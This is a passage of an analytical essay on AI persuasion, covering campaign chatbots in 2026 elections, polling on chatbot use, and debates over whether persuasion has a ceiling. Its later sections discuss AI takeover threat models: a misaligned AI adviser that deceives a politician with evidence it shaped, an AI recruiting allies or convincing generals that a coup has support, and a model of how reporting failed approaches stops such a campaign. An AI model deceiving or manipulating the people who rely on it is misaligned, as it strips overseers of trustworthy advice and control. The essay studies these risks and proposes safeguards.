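AI played a part in some incidents. Tech Policy Press's *The AI Election Panic* describes automated calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage up to 20,000 people from voting. It also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. This is good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a small one, because nobody can compare a national election with the same election without AI. The technology has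 also changed since then. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned that the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability."

By the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns were using AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day using campaign-approved material, and that some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one because he wanted more voters to feel that his campaign listened to them, though he says he is "personally pretty against AI".

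Like the Meta advertisements, the bots drew little engagement. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired a company called Convos to message voters. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Convos contacted more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, a response rate of about 1%. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that another firm's 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, also about 1%.

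The texts in Wisconsin went to voters whom the group had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio quotes one in which the bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Even if every conversation had matched the initial 13-point effect in the immigration experiment, reaching 10,000 people would have changed 1,300 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, so the bot almost certainly didn't decide the race, though it might matter in a very close one. These reports count conversations and include no control group, so they can't show whether the bots changed any votes.

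### When people start the conversation themselves

Unlike campaigns, chatbot companies don't have to interrupt people to get their attention. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and 4% use them almost constantly. It also reports that one in ten use them for emotional support.

Far fewer people use chatbots for news or politics. In August 2026, 15% of adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% said they never did, according to Haner (2026) in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. In October, Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of 5,273 adults had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. AI-written summaries in search results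 reach many more people, as Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, and people can see them without opening a chatbot.

| What American adults reported in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| See AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% |
| Use chatbots | About 50% |
| Use chatbots daily | About 25% |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
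| Used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news | 1% |

An earlier poll suggested more political use. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), 15% of 1,892 registered voters said in May that they planned to seek political information from chatbots. Registered voters are more interested in politics than adults in general, and people don't always do what they plan.

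Even 8% of the country's roughly 260 million adults is about 21 million people, 19 times as many as would have talked to the researchers' chatbot if half the country had seen the Meta advertisement. If a widely used chatbot moved these people by 5 points in the same direction, national opinion would shift by 0.4 points, or about a million people. This estimate is probably too high for votes between candidates, since the 5 points came from an experiment on a policy. But an effect of that size could decide a close election, and nobody would be able to distinguish it from other influences on voters.

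Getting people's attention has become easier for whoever controls a popular chatbot, but much less so for everyone else. A campaign or foreign government can't just tell ChatGPT what to say, so it would have to build a chatbot that people chose to use, influence a company that already has one, or pay for people's attention as before.

What people ask chatbots also limits the opportunity for persuasion. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, summarise research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that 5% to 18% of the queries in his collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of these asked for facts, such as an election date, and far fewer asked for a judgement, such as which candidate to choose. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some voters who did ask for a judgement. McQue (2026),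 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that some chatbots recommended candidates.

People who ask for facts can still be persuaded by the answer. Most of the 8% wanted information about candidates or issues, and the AI persuaders in the experiments worked largely by supplying facts. The letters to Oregon voters in 2008 also changed votes by telling people something they didn't know about their senator. A chatbot could do the same by mentioning only some parts of a candidate's record, even if everything it wrote was true.

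Small effects could also build up with regular use. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it shrank by about 3% a day. At that rate, a chatbot that moved someone by 0.3 points every day would shift them by about 6 points after a month, and the total would level off at about 10 points (0.3/0.03). Researchers haven't tested this with daily conversations, and the shift would be smaller if people grew used to the arguments or lost interest in the subject.

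### Rivals and distrust

If rival campaigns used equally good chatbots and reached the same people, their effects might still largely offset each other. In field experiments, early gains from campaign contact had usually disappeared by election day, perhaps partly because voters kept hearing from both sides.

Even if both sides' chatbots were equally persuasive, their effects wouldn't cancel out if one reached more voters. If one side's chatbot talked to 8% of voters and the other's to 1%, and each moved the people it talked to by 4 points, the first side would gain (8% − 1%) × 4, or 0.28 points overall. Chatbot conversations are also harder to answer than advertisements, because a campaign can see its opponent's television advertisement but not what a chatbot told a voter in private.

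Chatbots may protect people from other persuaders. Many people who used them for election information wanted to check facts. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots' answers about voter eligibility and how, when and where to vote were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, found that six chatbots did well at rejecting election conspiracy theories. A voter who checks a campaign's text with a chatbot has an independent source, just as Allan Brooks had one when he asked Gemini about his mathematics. But someone who checks everything with the same chatbot has no such protection if that chatbot is misleading them.

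Distrust of AI is widespread. More Americans expect AI to affect them negatively than positively, according to Pew Research Center, and Haner reports that 57% of people who get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. But distrust seems to have had little effect on people already in a conversation. In the immigration experiment, participants whose chatbot said it was an AI were persuaded as much as those whose chatbot said it was human, both immediately and five weeks later.

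The result may not hold outside a study. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* suggests that people who knew they were taking part in research may have seen the AI as more neutral than they would see a campaign's bot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in the United States and Britain, asked people to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had sent either a person or a chatbot to change their mind. Distrust could make people less likely to reply to such an approach, even if it didn't make the conversations less persuasive. Distrust is less of an obstacle for a chatbot that people already use, since half of American adults use one despite the country's doubts about AI.

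## Whether small observed effects imply an upper limit

People who doubt that AI could ever persuade much better than humans usually reason from the record of human persuasion. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human persuaders have tried hard for a long time.
2. Their effects are small.
3. The effects are small because of how listeners' minds work.
4. So a more intelligent persuader would gain little.

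If listeners' minds limit how far people can be persuaded, and human persuaders have already come close to that limit, then no persuader could do much better. People's long efforts to persuade each other and the small effects observed matter mainly as evidence that listeners' minds keep the effects small, and this evidence is weaker than it looks.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that listeners' minds set the limit and a 50% chance that something else does, such as the persuaders' own shortcomings or a lack of attention. Small effects are likely either way, say 95% in the first case and 80% in the second. By Bayes' rule, seeing small effects raises the probability that listeners' minds set the limit from 50% to (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80), or about 54%. Finding small effects from another hundred leaflets wouldn't add much, because whatever explains the first result probably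 explains the rest.

### How hard human persuaders have tried

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, points out that whole industries and academic fields, from advertising to government influence operations, have long worked on refining persuasion. Language models might therefore add almost nothing to what they have found.

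The argument also has an evolutionary version. The ability to persuade others has probably helped people survive and have children for as long as humans have talked, whereas skill at algebra hasn't. Natural selection may therefore have made humans much better at persuasion than at mathematics, leaving less room for a machine to improve on them.

Both versions are about human persuaders only. If racehorses stopped getting faster after centuries of breeding for speed, we would learn something about horses but nothing about how fast a car could cover the course. Every human persuader has had to speak or write at human speed, rely on human memory and hold one conversation at a time. Natural selection also acted on people talking to their neighbours, so it can't have prepared anyone to produce a 300-word answer on fuel duty in a second or two.

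People have spent a great deal of time and money on persuasion, but much of that effort went into persuading others rather than finding out what persuades them. People have run careful tests for only a few decades, and even recent campaigns could not reliably predict which of their own advertisements would work.

### How small the effects are

Persuasion has almost no effect late in an American general election, but it has larger effects on ballot measures and much larger ones when an AI responds to the evidence a person gives for a conspiracy theory. The effects of growing up under Nazi rule were still visible half a century later. The small effects come mostly from brief contact with voters who already know the candidates.

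A defender of the ceiling argument could narrow it to those cases and claim, for example, that a brilliant AI will struggle to get a committed Republican to vote for a Democrat in October. That argument would be fairly convincing, but it would no longer be about persuasion in general.

### Whether listeners' minds are the cause

Simon and Altay attributed AI's small effect on the 2024 elections partly to overloaded audiences and campaigns' limited use of the technology. Neither reason has much to do with how people weigh a message once they have read it.

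In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli examines the gap between studies of AI persuasion and everyday life. He argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its results should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. He uses this to test whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to vaguer ones, because persuasion is a rare vague task on which researchers can compare test scores with real events.

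The gap could mean that listeners can be persuaded but persuaders can't get their attention, in which case the limit is on reaching people. Or it could mean that paid participants shift their answers on a slider more readily than they change anything they care about, in which case the limit is in the listeners themselves. The low response rates to chatbot advertisements and campaign texts favour the first explanation, but they don't exclude the second, since hardly anybody has measured what happens to voters who do reply.

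*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) accepts, on evolutionary grounds, that short interactions with untrusted strangers shouldn't easily change what people do in important matters. It adds that time for personal interaction is scarce. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, although this is hard to measure, and no campaign can give every voter that kind of relationship. An AI that many people talked to for hours might therefore change opinions a great deal, even if it were no more persuasive per minute than a human.

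Resistance also depends on whether people think they are talking to a person or an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's first answer. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

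Tomaino argues that people stop defending their own opinions against an AI because they see no point in trying to change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. If this is right, part of what looks like a fixed defence against persuasion is a habit of arguing back, which people keep up only when they expect it to have an effect.

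The effect may be confined to subjects like exercise. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was an AI or a human. People may also defend a political view out of loyalty, even when they can't change their opponent's mind.

### The case that persuasion has a low skill ceiling

The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has a better argument for a limit, because it doesn't rest only on past failures. He points out that fields differ in how much skill can achieve. Tic-tac-toe has a very low ceiling, because two careful children will always draw, and a superintelligence would also draw against them. Medicine and law have moderately high ceilings. In chess and mathematics, a tiny group dominates everybody else, and chess ratings measure the gaps precisely.

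He thinks high ceilings are rare and mostly occur where the rules are clear, success is easy to measure and chance plays little part. Persuasion has none of these features. Its outcomes depend on moods and events that nobody controls, and people notice hostile attempts and resist them. He adds that famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, so we can't easily tell talent from being the right person at the right moment. Among salespeople, he says, skill matters up to a fairly low bar, and beyond that the best predictors of success are finding the right audience and making many attempts.

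Suppose luck decides 80 of every 100 contests and the better player wins the other 20. A perfect player would win only 60 of the 100 against a poor one (half of the 80, plus the 20). If luck decided only 10, the perfect player would win 95. So a large difference in skill can look small when luck decides most contests.

But the slight advantage adds up. A player who wins 60% of single contests has about a 98% chance of winning most of a series of 101. Casinos profit this way, although nobody can predict a single spin of the wheel. Noise therefore gives much more protection to one particular person whom a persuader needs to win over than to a population. Gietelink Oldenziel's remark about salespeople suggests the same, because a system that can make a million attempts has what he thinks matters most.

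His point about resistance is harder to answer, because people can resist being persuaded, whereas a protein doesn't change shape to avoid having its structure predicted. A customer who feels pressured, for example, will leave the shop.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction based on a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI can far surpass humans in only a few real-world mental tasks, mostly those where speed matters, as in chess. Elsewhere they expect a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster or persuader could avoid because the events are partly random, and they think trained humans are already close to that minimum.

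Their two examples are forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of humans using simple automated tools.

The condition about self-interest affects which experiments can refute the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that subjects in tests of AI persuasion lose little or nothing by being persuaded. One evaluation asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. By that standard, the contests with champion debaters don't refute them, because participants only rated policies or gave away part of a £1 bonus.

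Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that they weren't sure how much slack to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience, which makes their prediction hard to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when the AI had to write at human speed and length. If slow typing is a minor limitation, the tie is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If it isn't, the AI has already outperformed trained humans at changing opinions, though not yet at talking people into acts that harm them. The debaters also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, so nobody has tested the teams with tools mentioned in the prediction.

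A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists the claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. Its best argument is that people can mistake a human limit for an irreducible one. Protein structure prediction had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90%. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. Speed alone explains neither case. But these fields have clear answers, and Gietelink Oldenziel would expect them to have high ceilings.

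Forecasting is a fairer comparison, since it is noisy too. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Others told him of similar successes, and he believes them. But people who lost money had less reason to tell him, and a trading system may profit from speed as well as accuracy. Still, if AI does pull ahead of the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor's way of spotting a limit will have failed in one of the two fields where they applied it.

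Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now describe advanced AI as a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the bottleneck is how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Persuading somebody over months looks more like an open-ended task, so their general view still gives some support to the old prediction.

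The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any calculation about what AI can't do irrelevant. That may be true of limits in the persuader, but self-improvement wouldn't remove a limit in the target, just as it wouldn't let a system beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe.

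### Cult leaders and absolute zero

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could create cults better than the best cult leaders in history. He could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who would convert everyone, including people who would normally never join a cult.

Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who places a limit at the most extreme case yet seen. Socrates might have supposed that nothing could be colder than about 40°F, since Athens seldom was. Physicists later used experiments and theory to show that there is a lowest possible temperature, far below 40°F, but nobody has established a limit on persuasion in this way.

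Alexander also thought nostalgebraist was looking at the wrong people, because a cult leader who succeeds on a large enough scale stops being called one. He ranked Hitler above Hubbard and Muhammad above Hitler, while stressing that he was praising Muhammad's genius for building a movement, not accusing him of manipulation.

Alexander's examples are weaker than the comparison with temperature. Hitler's speeches seem to have won him few votes in the places where he gave them. Muhammad's movement grew partly by conquest, as Alexander's own account shows, and its later growth owed much to people who never met him. Alexander chose his cases from the most successful movements ever, so some of their success must have been luck.

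The temperature argument shows that we need a reason before assuming that the limit on persuasion is near the best human persuader. Mercier's theory gives such a reason only for persuaders who have no sound case to make. Still, the limit could be only slightly above Hubbard's level, even though we don't know where it is.

The two men were also disputing slightly different claims. A leader could do much better than Hubbard and still be unable to convert everyone. Scientology never won more than a small share of the public, so even a leader ten times as successful would leave most people unmoved.

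### Putting the best human abilities together

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think that humans are near the limit of persuasion. He argues that a system could in principle imitate the best human persuaders, since they exist, and could then be given further advantages. It could read every signal in the other person's words and manner, have unlimited time to think, draw on a vast store of knowledge, and never lose its temper. It could also rehearse the conversation against simulated listeners, as a chess program searches through moves. He calls the result a "persuasion monster".

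The gain from combining persuaders' abilities depends on whether different persuaders win over different people. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 5% of an audience. If they win over ten separate groups, a system that could imitate all ten, and knew which to use on whom, would win over half the audience. If they all win over the same easily led people, it would win over 5%. In the fraudsters' records, a small minority paid again and again, which suggests that the groups overlap a good deal.

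Experiments have tested simplified versions of two of Mowshowitz's ingredients. Giving a model information about the listener helped very little, and letting it choose the best of several replies, a search that looks one reply ahead, brought only modest gains. These were early attempts, though, and a search that looked ten replies ahead might do much better.

Practice is the hardest thing to supply for an AI learning to persuade. A chess program can play itself millions of times overnight and gets each result immediately. A persuader has to wait for real people to respond, and it may take months to learn whether they changed their minds. Simulated listeners would remove this delay only if they reacted as real people do. So persuasion could have a high limit that AI approaches slowly, and for years the results might look the same as if the limit were low.

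### A modest edge and a few allies

Some people who worry about AI takeover think it hardly matters how high the limit on persuasion is. The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* starts from the fact that humans have taken over countries with human abilities. An AI that backed several ambitious people could also wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did when he failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The essay also suggests that the heads of AI companies would be early targets, because they are inclined to believe their own product is benevolent and their systems write code and talk to people all over the world.

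In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch likewise uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best humans in several respects, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, which is well short of mind control. Some of the most useful targets are beliefs about other people. If each general in a capital comes to think that all the others support a coup, each may join it without any change in loyalties, and the belief becomes true. The Rwandan broadcasts may have worked partly this way.

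A standard reply is that power is contested and society reacts. People adapt to a new trick, or even to something that merely looks odd, whereas flawed software will fall to the same attack every time. A comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay in a dispute over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls world takeover "a two-place function" because it depends on both the AI and how people, with their own AI systems, respond. On this view, no fixed level of ability guarantees success.

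Some arithmetic helps to weigh the two sides. Suppose that a persuader approaches one well-placed person after another. Each approach succeeds with probability s. When it fails, the person reports it with probability r, and a report ends the campaign. The persuader continues until one or the other happens, so

chance of winning an ally before a report = s/(s + (1 − s) × r)

The table compares a human persuader who succeeds once in 50 attempts with an AI that does twice as well.

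| Failed approaches that people report | Human (s = 2%) | AI (s = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 81% |
| 5% | 29% | 45% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% |

When hardly anyone reports a failed approach, even the weaker persuader will probably find an ally, but when half of the targets report it, doubling the persuader's skill still leaves it with little chance. In this model, reporting matters more than the persuader's skill. This assumes that attempts are independent and that a report ends all further attempts. But an AI that works through several apparently unconnected people could continue after a report, and a target might not recognise a friendly suggestion as an approach.

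Gaining one ally is also far from enough to take over a government. If a persuader needed eight people to cooperate and had a 45% chance with each, all eight would cooperate less than once in 500 tries.

### Trusting an adviser that has usually been right

Vigilant people trust advisers who have proved reliable, so a reliable adviser doesn't need to overcome their vigilance. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI has long given excellent advice. After the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that one of the politician's longtime advisers is secretly working against them. It has also had a hand in all the evidence that seems to support this, which includes the chief of staff noticing the adviser's absences, a think tank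 report criticising the adviser's record, and angry emails from constituents.

The essay claims only that the AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, not that it could make anyone believe that 1 + 1 = 3. The politician in the essay checks the source's record and finds it excellent, then looks for other evidence and finds some. These are the checks Sperber and colleagues expect a vigilant person to make.

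Bayes' rule shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that the AI would accuse 99% of disloyal advisers but only 1% of loyal ones. One accusation raises the chance to 50%. If two more sources of the same quality agree, and the politician takes them to be independent, it rises to 99.99%. But if both got their information from the AI, they add no evidence, and the chance should stay at 50%. Even 50% is too high, because the AI earned its track record on road repairs, where it had no reason to lie.

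The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. The essay replies that the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on its networks. The second is that people don't believe what they have reason not to believe. The essay replies that a useful adviser gives people every reason to keep believing what it tells them. The third is that the truth will come out. The essay replies that the same AI may be choosing what the politician reads, and that people who hear a correction often ignore it, as tobacco executives long did.

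People can withdraw their trust, however. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude less often after it had argued against an answer they were sure of. An adviser that wants to keep its influence therefore can't lie often, because each lie puts the whole relationship at risk. But a single lie at the right time may be enough, and the politician, unlike the quiz takers, has no answer of their own to compare with the adviser's. Similarly, an accountant whom a firm has trusted for 20 years is in the best position to steal from it, and an outside auditor is usually the one who notices.

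Rival AI systems could act as the auditor. According to the essay, they might not want to expose one another or be in a position to, and a politician who heard two AIs disagree might simply pick one. The essay also predicts that people who distrust their AI will lose out to faster competitors, which seems too pessimistic, since firms pay for audits and survive. It proposes similar safeguards: deploying AIs with conflicting goals so that they can catch each other's lies, keeping copies of one AI from sharing a large memory across government, and having outside researchers publicise any lie they find. The scenario assumes that an AI is trying to deceive and that its makers haven't been able to correct it.

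### What counts as persuasion

Evidence can't settle some of these disputes, because the two sides define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Linch's definition includes lying, emotional pressure and selective use of true facts, and excludes only crude threats and plain payment. If the definition also includes blackmail and bribery, superhuman persuasion is very easy to imagine.

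Trade is a harder case. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* describes how Lyndon Johnson became powerful as the Democratic leader, a post with almost no formal authority, after both of his predecessors had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as tradable, found senators places they preferred, and earned their gratitude, though many of them disliked and distrusted him. Several people therefore held the same job with very different results, which is the evidence of political talent that Gietelink Oldenziel said was missing. But Johnson's talent was for finding deals, and the senators were right to accept them.

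An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more deals than Johnson did. Resistance to persuasion wouldn't stop it, since each person would gain from agreeing. They might all end up regretting the power it had gathered, but anyone who refused alone would lose a lot and change almost nothing. Competing AIs could offer better terms and keep any one of them from gaining too much power, provided that none got far ahead.

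Other disagreements are about facts. An experiment could test whether a stronger model beats a champion debater when both write at the same speed, which would help decide between Mowshowitz's view and Gietelink Oldenziel's. Long studies of people who use one chatbot every day could measure how much they defer to it, and whether they stop when it misleads them. Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction directly would mean trying to talk volunteers into harming themselves, so the evidence will probably come from fraud cases.

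Their condition also has to specify whose view of self-interest counts. A victim who sends $15,000 to a romance scammer believes the money is well spent, and the politician who dismisses a loyal adviser thinks it prudent. If the victim's own view counts, hardly anybody acts against their interests, and the prediction is almost empty. If an informed outsider's view counts, every successful fraud is an example, and an AI would have to exceed the already high level of persuasion that human fraudsters achieve.
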